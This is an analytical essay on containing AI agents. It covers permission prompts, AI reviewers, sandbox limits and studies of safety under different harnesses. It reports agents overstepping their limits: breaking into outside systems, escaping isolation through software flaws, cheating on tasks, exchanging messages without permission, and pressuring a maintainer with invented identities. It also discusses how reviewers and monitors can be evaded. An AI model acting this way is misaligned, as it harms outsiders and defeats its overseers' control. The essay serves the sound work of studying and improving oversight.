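A well-configured sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts. Anthropic reports an 84 per cent drop in Claude Code, as cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

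### Do people read approval prompts?

In their glossary, Saltzer and Schroeder define a prescript as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates an opportunity for human judgement. An approval prompt creates that opportunity only if the user reads it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. This figure alone is weak evidence that users are inattentive, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous.

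A test with known dangerous commands is more informative. According to the website Hyrax, human testers in Anthropic's study stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier stopped 937 (89 per cent). The testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its product, and people may take more care with their own servers than testers do. Even so, the decline within a session fits earlier research. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites studies in which users paid less attention to repeated warnings over time and often failed to understand the requests they saw.

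Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes. Many of those rejections probably concern the quality of a plan rather than its safety, but they suggest that people read a request when it covers a meaningful piece of work. Experienced users approve actions automatically more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that they supervise differently.

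### Replacing the person with a second model

OpenAI's Auto-review, like Claude Code's auto mode, has a model do most of the reviewing. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 of those and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, so the user had to deal with only three cases.

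A reviewer that refuses everything will catch every dangerous action, so a catch rate means little unless we also know how many harmless actions the reviewer blocks. Trębacz and colleagues report both. The reviewer they studied approved 99.1 per cent of real requests to leave the sandbox. In artificial tests, it stopped 90.3 per cent of cases in which an agent went too far on its own and 99.3 per cent of cases involving injected instructions.

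The second figure, a miss rate of 0.7 per cent, is less reassuring when someone is deliberately trying to get past the reviewer. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would have about an even chance of at least one success. Codex limits the number of attempts by stopping a run after repeated refusals. Trębacz and colleagues don't claim that the reviewer guarantees security, and their testers misled it into approving some commands. The reviewer also doesn't check what happens inside the sandbox, so Codex could delete the wrong logs in a version-controlled folder without review.

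Convenience also has measurable benefits. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Auto mode may not have caused all of the difference, because the most productive developers may also be the quickest to adopt a new mode.

### What a prompt should ask

Fewer approval prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested approval policies in simulations. In one scenario, asking about individual payments gave no protection against a series of small ones, while a limit on the total stopped them in every case. Designs that tied approval to an action's exact effects completed all 97 harmless tasks with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. However, simulated approvers, unlike people, don't get tired or click without reading.

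Prompts could also be easier to judge. Most show the command, but few people can tell exactly which files `find . -name "*.log" -mtime +30 -delete` will delete. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether the user can undo an action. Here, the harness could first run the search without `-delete`, then report facts the user could check in a few seconds: the command will remove 43 files, the newest is 31 days old, and last night's backup contains them all.

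## Does the infrastructure set the limits of what a model can do?

A harness can report facts to the server's owner before a deletion because the command has to pass through other software before any file disappears. This suggests a general argument that a model, however capable, can never do more than the systems around it allow:

1. A model only produces tokens (strictly, the scores from which a sampler picks them).
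2. Tokens have no effect on the outside world until other software or a person acts on them.
3. That software can refuse to act.
4. Therefore the infrastructure sets the limits of the model's effects.

The claims about tokens are hard to dispute. The argument's weak point is the word "can", because a system that can refuse an operation may still allow it. The conclusion is reassuring only if the software refuses everything its owner would want it to refuse. The argument also leaves out cases where a person is the one who acts. Both gaps mattered in the summer of 2026, when AI agents in security tests got into strangers' computers.

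### The case for the argument

A model has to run somewhere, and a large one needs a lot of memory. Take a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, the size of Mistral Large 4, and store each parameter in one byte. The weights then take up 1.05 terabytes. With accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic) that hold 80 gigabytes each, the number required is

1,050 / 80 ≈ 13.1

which means 14 in practice. They leave 70 gigabytes for the KV cache and everything else. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights would fill most of seven accelerators.

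A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold about 3 per cent of the one-byte version. It could keep the file on a disc and reread it for every token, but at 5 gigabytes per second each pass would take three and a half minutes, and a command of twenty tokens would take 70 minutes. Models that use only some of their weights for each token would be faster, but still far too slow for most work.

An agent built on such a model therefore can't move itself to just any computer it breaks into, and whoever controls the accelerators can switch it off. But hardware limits where a model runs much more than what it does. A model can send a short command to a server on another continent without moving its weights. Anyone with enough money can also rent 14 accelerators.

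The argument is also strong for software. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* contrasts limits in the environment, which restrict what an agent can reach, with training and classifiers, which affect only what it tends to do. A password that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it, however many times an attacker tries. In one benchmark of injected instructions, by contrast, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6 per cent of the time when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts.

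In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included a request to send out login keys. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeats. Defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had little to detect, because the instruction came from the user. Denying Claude access to the keys would have prevented it from sending them every time.

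### Limits that exist only on paper

A system's code and settings determine what it refuses, which may not match what its owner intended. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a large gap between intended and actual restrictions. The test prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the machines connected. Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

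In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, harmful software that it had published ran on 15 real systems.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the problem in six. The earliest dated from April, and nobody noticed until the review in July. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't detected anything either. A missing limit can probably stay hidden for a long time because most agents finish or fail without reaching the place where it should be.

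The infrastructure did limit Claude, but the limit was further out than Anthropic believed. Read this way, the argument holds, but its conclusion is much less useful, because every program's effects extend as far as the systems around it allow. An owner learns something from this only by finding out what those systems actually allow, and a prompt that describes the intended setup is no evidence of that.

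With the network open, the outcome depended more on the model. Opus 4.7 identified the target as real in its written reasoning in all four runs, but never stopped an attack because of this. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. A newer internal model stopped after concluding that its target was real, although it had already broken in. Anthropic cautions that these were three different situations and not a controlled comparison of the models.

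A limit can also work as specified and still allow harm. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, has a network filter that must allow traffic to Anthropic's own servers. An outside report showed that an attacker could use this permission to steal a user's files. The filter checked the destination correctly, but its designers hadn't considered everything someone could do there. Anthropic now treats permission to contact an address as permission to use every function available there.

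### When a person is the last check

A chatbot with no tools can still print a deletion command, and the reader can paste it into a shell. In the graph of services from the previous section, an arrow leads from the model to anyone who reads its output, and from them to everything they can change. An operating system blocks requests according to fixed rules, but whether a person refuses one depends on their attention, their knowledge and how persuasive the text is.

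*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise in which seven models had open internet access and the misuse filters were off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

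Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates, 21 and 3 per cent of runs, are poor estimates of how often either model would behave this way elsewhere. Some agents found and reused accounts and files that earlier agents had left online, so the runs weren't independent. Mistakes in some of the prompts also made the exercise look impossible within its rules, though agents overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

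No agent broke into AISI's other systems in these runs, but none tried, so the runs were not a real test of the sandbox. The harmful text left through a connection that AISI had permitted, and a maintainer then had to judge it. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. One correct refusal is weak evidence that people will usually refuse. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, although someone reviewing a stranger's code has more reason to be suspicious.

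Software can restrict people too. For example, a project can require two maintainers to approve each change, or run automatic checks before a release. These measures help, but somebody must still have the authority to publish the software, and a model's text can reach that person as well.

### Why owners widen the limits

The owner of a system can loosen or remove even a correctly built limit. According to Anthropic's account of how it contains Claude, the company would have refused a year earlier to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. That level of access is now routine at Anthropic, which says its developers are more productive as a result.

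Claude.ai runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's own files. A mistake there can do very little damage, but the assistant also can't tidy up those files. As models become able to do more valuable work, their owners lose more by limiting them tightly.

AISI made a similar trade-off. Its agents had open internet access partly so that they could download tools, and the institute had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. It admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

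In both cases the owner still set the limit, so the bounding argument is still formally correct. But it doesn't support the common inference that a better model is no more dangerous inside good infrastructure. A better model is more useful, so its owner has a stronger reason to give it access that a worse one never had.

### When the strength of a limit depends on the model

Unlike in the Anthropic and AISI cases, where nothing blocked the agents from reaching the internet, OpenAI had blocked its agents' access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in its training and test environments reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal service they were allowed to use. In July 2026, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for test answers. They ran code on dozens of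 its servers and obtained some private data. They later gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI, although the company reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI's security team responded to an outage on 4 July by closing one known route and rebuilding the service, but by 8 July agents had internet access again. Agents that were supposed to work separately also used the shared service to exchange messages, so one agent's discovery could help the others.

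A simple formula shows why a limit that holds against one model may fail against another. Let p be the probability that a single run finds a way through, and n the number of independent runs. The probability that at least one run gets through is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an operator makes 10,000 runs in the same sandbox with the same settings. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of breaching the sandbox on each run, the probability of at least one breach is about 1 per cent. With a model whose chance is one in a thousand, a breach is almost certain. These figures assume that the runs are independent. If agents can share what they find, the first breach makes others much more likely.

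The task and the effort allowed also affect p. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had not been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, and most of the activity came from agents using very large amounts of reasoning. A sandbox that has contained agents through thousands of easy tasks may therefore be less secure when agents work on tasks they cannot solve.

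The earlier definition of effective access needs a small change. For a model M, it becomes

E(M) = {v in V : a path of arrows that M can use leads from the agent to v}

The arrows now include flaws as well as permitted connections. For a model that couldn't find the flaws, E(M) might have contained little more than the test machine and the internal service. For the model behind most of the incident, it contained Hugging Face's servers and an OpenAI research cluster. E(M) can also grow during a run, since an agent that finds a password can use it in the next step. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), engineering professor Daniel Alabi says operators should reassess a long task whenever it gains a new capability, rather than only at the start.

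The evidence is mixed on how exceptional the model had to be. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about sandboxing, quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek's view that an openly published model from 2025, with a suitable harness, could have escaped in this way from most networks. Ptacek gave this opinion in July, before OpenAI published the details. The previously unknown flaws count against his view, but some of the weaknesses were more ordinary. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the service without fixing an operating-system flaw that had been public for weeks.

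Some limits depend much less on how capable the model is. If a machine has no physical connection to a network, a better model can't reach the network by finding a flaw in a filter, and no model can fit a terabyte of weights into a laptop's memory. ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* suggests that OpenAI could have kept such a capable model on machines cut off from all networks. OpenAI had connected the internal service so that agents could install software, but engineers could in principle have loaded that software in advance. That would have made the tests less convenient and perhaps less realistic.

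### Configuration failures, or proof that isolation is not enough?

Commentators drew opposite lessons from these events. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (Klonick, 2026) gives the fullest case that ordinary negligence explains what happened at OpenAI. Klonick, a law professor, argues that the company switched off its own safeguards, built its containment badly and then described the result as a sign of its models' power. In Klonick's view, talk of escaping machines helps sell the product and leads lawmakers towards emergency shutdown powers. Klonick would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of test environments and liability for harm to outsiders.

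Anthropic interprets its own three incidents similarly, as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It has an obvious interest in that interpretation, but the facts support it, because a closed network would have prevented all three incidents.

For OpenAI, the evidence is more mixed. Klonick wrote four weeks before the company's full account, and the claim that someone had left the door open fits that account only in part. Several limits were missing, but the isolation was in place and failed. The three sets of tests involved different limits:

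| Tests | Limit | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Block on internet access | Missing by mistake |
| Anthropic | Live monitoring of the runs | Missing |
| OpenAI | Isolation from the internet | Present and failed, then failed again after a repair |
| OpenAI | Isolation of agents from one another | Present and failed |
| OpenAI | Safeguards and monitors used elsewhere in the company | Missing, because OpenAI hadn't extended them to these tests |
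| AISI | Restrictions on internet access | Missing by choice |
| AISI | Sandbox around AISI's other systems | Present and held, though no agent tried to break it |
| AISI | Review by the project's maintainer | Present and held |

The missing safeguards seem to have mattered a great deal. When OpenAI later reran the test with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt, the model attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often in some settings. The company estimates that its current monitor, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it improved the monitor.

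OpenAI also failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says that one internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand the significance of this.

The opposing view is that better isolation would not have been enough. In its analysis, OpenAI blames the models' behaviour as well as its security. The agents cheated on tasks, persisted with apparently impossible ones, communicated without permission and took on goals from one another. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, describes the events as a loss of control and says that agents took over a large part of OpenAI's systems. He goes further than OpenAI, which reports that agents gained full control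 of one research cluster.

Outsiders can check only some of this. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but the analysis covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Much of the evidence about earlier warnings and how the behaviour developed in training comes from OpenAI.

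A stronger reason to doubt isolation is that useful agents need contact with something outside the sandbox. Willison also quotes Green, who points out that agents in separate sandboxes influenced each other through a shared store of software, and that email or shared documents could connect agents that different people run in the same way. This can happen without a flaw in the sandbox, because such agents are meant to read and write messages. Isolation can also make supervision harder. Anthropic's customers found that the virtual machine around Claude Cowork prevented their own security software from monitoring activity inside it.

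Repeated failures also weaken the advice to configure systems correctly. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists similar incidents with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which breached an outside company's systems, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which used an unintended internet connection to look up answers. In September, after strengthening its isolation, OpenAI paused training again because an agent had reached an outside chatbot. Each failure may have had a simple fix, but if well-funded specialists keep making such mistakes, it isn't a good plan to depend on avoiding them.

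The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Configuration almost completely explains Anthropic's incidents. For OpenAI's, any one of several changes could have prevented the breach or made it much less likely: no connection to the shared service, live monitoring, the production harness, or a model that stopped when a task looked impossible. Calling the lack of any one of these the real cause mostly reflects which one the speaker thinks should have been in place. Better isolation would have prevented most of this harm, but the evidence shows that an operator shouldn't rely on isolation alone when the agents are good at finding flaws.

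### What survives of the argument

None of these objections refutes the claim that every effect a model has passes through something outside it. Even the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed OpenAI's accelerators, a flawed service and a network connection, and each of these gave somebody a chance to stop them. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the first alert. OpenAI could have done the same in May if the right people had understood what its staff had seen.

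Owners control a model's effects through its infrastructure only if the limits actually exist, cover the people who read the output, stay in place when they become inconvenient, and can withstand the particular model. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* observes that in some of the incidents the instructions set one boundary while the technology enforced another. An owner can guard against this mismatch by testing the connections, for example by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before the agent starts.

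Such a test has to include the model as well as the settings, because a new model may be able to use a flaw that the old one never found.

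## Is safety a property of the model or of the system?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that the common assumption that a model can be safe or unsafe by itself is mostly false. Developers make this assumption when they publish safety scores for their models, and lawmakers make it when they ask whether a model is safe enough to release. The essay is mainly about misuse, meaning harm that a person causes with a model's help. If its argument is right, most defences belong outside the model, and it becomes harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong.

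### The argument from missing context

The argument has three steps:

1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on what somebody does with it.
2. The model often lacks that information, and a person who intends harm can leave it out of the request.
3. The model therefore can't reliably separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so nobody can settle most safety questions by examining or changing the model alone.

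Phishing is their clearest example. A phishing email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the malicious part is the web page it links to, which the model never sees. Suppose that one in 1,000 requests for a persuasive email comes from a phisher, and that phishers word their requests exactly as marketers do. A model that sees only the request will refuse the same share of both groups. To stop 90 per cent of the phishing, it has to refuse 90 per cent of the marketing, which means refusing 999 harmless requests for every harmful one.

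Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biological weapons. They say that information on making pathogens is already online, and that an attacker's harder problems, such as keeping cultures alive, mostly lead to general questions about laboratory work. They were judging the models of early 2024, and their argument becomes less reassuring as models get better at helping with the laboratory work itself. In their third example, a propagandist could use even a model that never wrote anything false, by asking it for accurate summaries of real news stories and adding the misleading context afterwards.

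Some researchers conclude that defences should mainly be placed where attackers use the output. Email scanners and lists of malicious sites can stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. A company that serves a model can also look for misuse across a whole account, which is easier than judging one request. If a phisher is only 1.05 times as likely as a marketer to send a given request, that request alone is almost no evidence of phishing. Over 200 independent requests of this kind, the combined likelihood ratio is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, which raises the odds that the account belongs to a phisher from 1 to 999 to about 17 to 1.

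The essay also recommends a different purpose for red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system or trying to misuse it. Narayanan and Kapoor think testers can always find some way to misuse a model, so testers should aim to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead this work. A developer that builds a powerful attack with its own model may find that it can't prevent the attack by changing the model, and would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

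### The exceptions

Narayanan and Kapoor grant a few exceptions. AI-generated sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. Memorised copyrighted text is another exception. They also listed intimate images of people who haven't consented, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether someone has consented. They still think it worthwhile for developers to have their models refuse to make any nude images.

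That last judgement weakens the third step of the argument, because it recommends a defence in the model even though the model lacks context. Refusing a type of request is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × B

Here p is the probability that such a request is harmful, given the information available to the model. H is the harm prevented by refusing a harmful request, and B is the benefit lost by refusing a harmless one. If p is 0.001, refusal does more good than harm only when H is more than 999 times B. H is probably smaller than that for a phishing email, especially since a phisher who is refused can write the message without help. It could easily be larger for detailed assistance with a pathogen.

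When a model lacks context, refusing therefore has a downside, but it isn't always a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that somebody outside the model still has to estimate p, H and B. But once a developer has made those estimates, it can train the resulting policy into the weights.

### Thick walls and relief valves

Safety engineers usually start from accidents rather than misuse, and they too treat safety as a property of the whole system. Kästner's textbook chapter *Safety* argues that neither software nor a trained model can be unsafe by itself. Harm becomes possible when a controller accelerates a vehicle, or when a doctor acts on a program's advice about radiation.

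The chapter separates safety from reliability, which is how dependably a component does what it should. It uses safety researcher Nancy Leveson's example of a tank that holds flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A tank with thinner walls can be safer if it has a valve that releases gas at a set pressure.

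In the log-file example, a more accurate model is like thicker walls, and a nightly backup is like the valve. With the backup, the model may delete the wrong file just as often, but the owner can restore it. Reliable parts can also cause an accident when combined. `find` and `xargs` each work as their manuals specify, but together they can cause one when a file name contains a space.

Kästner therefore recommends treating every model as an unreliable component and designing the system to handle its mistakes. This is good advice for the log files, but it is less complete for agents that look for ways around a restriction. Unlike gas behind a valve, an agent can study what restricts it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 found flaws in the software around them.

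### The case for safety in the model

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agrees with much of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay but rejects its general claim that safety is not a model property. Cullen argues that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that choosing between them takes case-by-case judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse isn't useless, so part of the disagreement is over how often it is the best measure.

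A large practical advantage of safety training is that it reaches every product built on the model. Suppose 1,000 companies build products on the same model, and each has a 5 per cent chance of forgetting a certain check. About 50 products will lack it. If the developer trains the model to behave well without the check, all 1,000 benefit, including those run by people who have never thought about the problem.

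A model's faults carry over into the products built on it. If a model tends to cheat when a task looks impossible, a coding assistant and a booking agent that use it will both inherit that tendency, as will later products. The companies that build these products can add checks around the model, but usually only its developer can retrain it to remove the fault.

The argument is even stronger for a developer that publishes its weights, because it cannot control the prompts, permissions or monitoring that other people use. The developer can decide only how to train the model and whether to release it. But training is weak protection against a determined misuser, since anyone with the weights can train the model further and remove many of its refusals. It protects ordinary users better, because they have no reason to tamper with the model.

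Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if the main defences lie outside the model, publishing its weights may make little difference to some risks. They recommend estimating the marginal risk, which is what a release adds to the risk from existing models and other technology. In 2024 they and their co-authors judged this risk low for automated searches for software flaws and substantial for non-consensual intimate images. The estimate for software flaws needs regular revision as models improve. They acknowledge that a company serving a closed model can monitor its users, while nobody can monitor how people use a downloaded model.

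The last reply concerns what happens when the outer limits fail. Roughly,

P(harm) = P(limits fail) × P(model acts harmfully, given that they fail)

If the system's limits on a model fail in one run in 100, and the model does harm in one in ten of those runs, harm occurs in one run in 1,000. Training that reduces the model's rate of harm in those runs to one in 100 would lower the risk tenfold, as would making the limits fail a tenth as often. The two probabilities can also affect each other, because a model that tries to get past its limits makes them more likely to fail.

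Anthropic's misconfigured tests in 2026 show why the second probability matters. Opus 4.7 had the relevant context and had concluded that its targets were real, but it carried on. Another model reached the same conclusion and stopped. An agent that reads files and databases often has far more context than a chatbot asked to write a single email, so the second step of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker for agents than for the cases they chose.

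### A dispute partly about a word

Some of this disagreement comes from different professional uses of "safety". *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes two traditions. Downstream safety is about a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on certain roads, at certain speeds and in certain weather. Upstream safety is about frontier models apart from any one application, and covers questions such as whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

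Suppose people from both traditions agreed on how often a model would contribute to harm in each of 100 different systems. If the rate were high in most of them, one group might call the model unsafe, while the other would insist on calling only the systems unsafe. More measurement wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it would be about how to use the word "unsafe". We call nitroglycerine dangerous although it does nothing until something sets it off, and we can call a model dangerous in the same sense as long as everyone knows what it means.

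People who agreed on the terms would still disagree about how much harm safety training prevents and how many harmless requests it blocks. They would also disagree about how much a model's behavior changes when the system around it changes. As with capability, a ranking of models by safety will depend on the harness if a new harness affects each model differently.

### Six models in four set-ups

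In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured this effect on six leading models of February 2026. The October version covers 60,112 scored responses to four benchmarks, which test social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). The over-refusal benchmark also contains some harmful requests that a model should refuse.

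Each model answered the questions in four set-ups:

- directly, with no harness
- in a ReAct loop, with a calculator, a notepad and a tool for searching the prompt
- with a critic, a second run of the same model that reviewed the first answer and could prompt one revision
- with map-reduce, in which the model split the question into parts, separate runs answered one part each, and a final run combined the results

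Overall, 75.9 per cent of direct answers counted as safe. The figure was 75.1 per cent with ReAct and 75.0 per cent with the critic, both within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating set-ups as equivalent. With map-reduce it was 68.6 per cent, which is 7.3 points lower than for direct answers, or one additional failure for every 14 questions.

Much of this drop came from missing answer options. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple choice, and splitting up a question usually removed the options. In a sample of 150 map-reduce runs, the first worker never received the options, and each of the others received them at most five times. The final step had the options again, but it was combining answers that the workers had mostly produced without them. When Gringras gave the options back to every worker on 200 questions, Opus 4.6 recovered 91 per cent of what it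 had lost, DeepSeek V3.2 66 per cent, Mistral Large 2 63 per cent and GPT-5.2 40 per cent. Llama 4 recovered nothing, so missing options can't be the whole cause.

The averages also hide large differences between models. These are the results for sycophancy, with each model's overall change under map-reduce in the last column:

| Model | Non-sycophantic answers, direct | Non-sycophantic answers, map-reduce | Change in points | Overall change in points |
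|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 | −6.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 | −15.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 | −6.1 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 | +0.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro has no usable sycophancy results, and its score on the other three benchmarks rose by 0.8 points. For the five models together, sycophancy changed by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 fell from first place to third, and its lead over Llama 4 shrank from 38 points to about 2. A company that chose Opus for its direct score and then ran it under map-reduce would have lost most of the advantage it wanted.

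One possible reason is that models split the questions differently. In many of these questions, the user describes their own politics or values before asking for an opinion. Opus repeated such details in its sub-questions for half of the questions and Llama 4 for about a quarter. When Opus repeated them, 18.7 per cent of its final answers were non-sycophantic, compared with 46.0 per cent when it didn't. Gringras found this pattern in a post hoc analysis and doesn't claim that it shows the cause.

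### Why the study supports neither side outright

The small average effects of ReAct and the critic support the view that a model's conduct stays much the same when the system around it changes. But a small average can hide changes in opposite directions. With the critic, models' accuracy rose from 96.8 to 98.6 per cent on bias questions whose passage doesn't contain the answer, where "unknown" is correct. It fell from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent on those whose passage does contain the answer.

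The wording of the harness's prompts seems to matter more here than the number of steps. In a follow-up experiment, every harness made the same four calls to the model. Mild instructions changed accuracy on the bias questions by less than 4 points, while aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered it in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points.

The format of the questions also affected the scores more than most harnesses did. On matched questions, 33.7 per cent of answers were non-sycophantic in multiple-choice form, compared with 53.3 per cent when models answered in their own words. GPT-5.2 came first in one format and Opus 4.6 in the other. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and another language model judged the free ones, so the gap doesn't reflect only a change in the models' behaviour. A reader therefore can't tell from a single safety score how much of it comes from the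 model, the harness or the question format.

Gringras built the test software largely with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. With Opus excluded, the map-reduce effect is still 5.6 points. The study didn't test harmful action, which is a more serious limit for the wider dispute. None of the tools could delete a file or send money, and the model called no tools in about three-quarters of the ReAct runs with step records. On two of the benchmarks, an "unsafe" response can be just a wrong answer to a factual question or a reading exercise.

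The results on refusals are closer to what people usually mean by safety. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2 refused 37.1 per cent of harmless requests instead of 57.1, but Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful ones, 83.2 per cent instead of 94.4. A harmful request may look harmless once a harness has divided it into parts. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same problem of missing context, but here the harness removes the context, even if nobody intends it to.

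### Does a refusal in chat carry over to tools?

Developers have done much of their safety training and testing on text. A model that refuses a request in chat may still carry it out when it has tools, and several recent studies have tested whether this happens.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote sets of matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each set made the same request in plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus wording that pressed the model to comply. The tools could do things such as wire money, retrieve a patient's record or change a student's grade. Fixed rules decided whether a call was unsafe, for example because it left out a required approval. The main measure is

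D = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) / (requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools available, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289, or 52 per cent. This share, D, was 29 per cent for Mistral 7B, 23 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B, 13 per cent for Gemma 3 27B and 10 per cent for Command R 7B. Command R's figure was low because it called a tool for only 11 per cent of the harmful requests, though every one of those calls was unsafe.

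The comparison changes the wording as well as the access to tools, because only the versions with tools mention them. Some of the gap may therefore come from the wording. The five models are open ones with 7 to 70 billion weights, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six more capable models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and half of their prompts described a goal without naming a tool. They counted cases in which a model attempted a forbidden tool call but refused the request in its final message. One model wrote that it had to follow data protection rules while calling tools to query and export clinical data. Even when the system prompt told models to check that each action was authorised, there were 219 such cases, roughly 5 per cent of the runs that used this prompt and an improper request.

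The measure uses only the message that follows all the tool calls, so in some of these cases the model may have looked at the data before declining to pass it on. That is better than handing the data over, but it is still a breach if the model had no right to look. In most of the test's domains, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden, which is a strict standard.

Cartagena and Teixeira report that Kumar and colleagues found that a browser agent based on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks that the model had refused in chat, though people had reworded the requests to get past its refusals. Gringras cites MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that safety training on chat-style prompts didn't prevent misconduct in agent tasks.

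These findings weaken the claim that a model keeps its good conduct when it is placed in a different system, at least when developers have taught that conduct only in conversation. But they don't show that conduct is unrelated to the weights. Gupta, Saha and colleagues measured a pattern of internal activity in their five models that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and that earlier research had linked to refusal. In four of the five, the pattern was weaker when tools were available. In all five, it tended to be weaker in cases where the model made unsafe calls. When one unsafe case and one safe case were picked at random, the pattern was weaker in the unsafe one 76 to 86 per cent of the time.

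When the researchers restored the signal to its level in chat, between 13 and 90 per cent of the unsafe calls disappeared, depending on the model. The model then usually called no tool instead of making a safer call. Part of what produces a refusal in chat therefore seems to be present but less active when the model can use tools. A developer could try to strengthen it by training on tool calls as well as text.

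System prompts also help, though how much depends on the model. With explicit safety reminders instead of a neutral prompt, D fell from 25 to 3 per cent for Gemma but only from 25 to 23 per cent for Mistral. Cartagena and Teixeira found a similar spread among their stronger models. Between the best and worst of three system prompts, the share of runs without a forbidden call changed by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and by 57 in the most sensitive. A model that behaves safely even under a careless prompt is very useful to a developer that can't control who writes the prompts. This robustness is a property of the model, although evaluators can find it only by testing the model in several systems.

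Cartagena and Teixeira also ran every model with and without software that blocked forbidden calls. They wrote the software themselves, so an independent test would be useful. Blocking reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. The block therefore protects the system's owner, but if somebody switches it off, the number of forbidden calls that go through will depend on the model.

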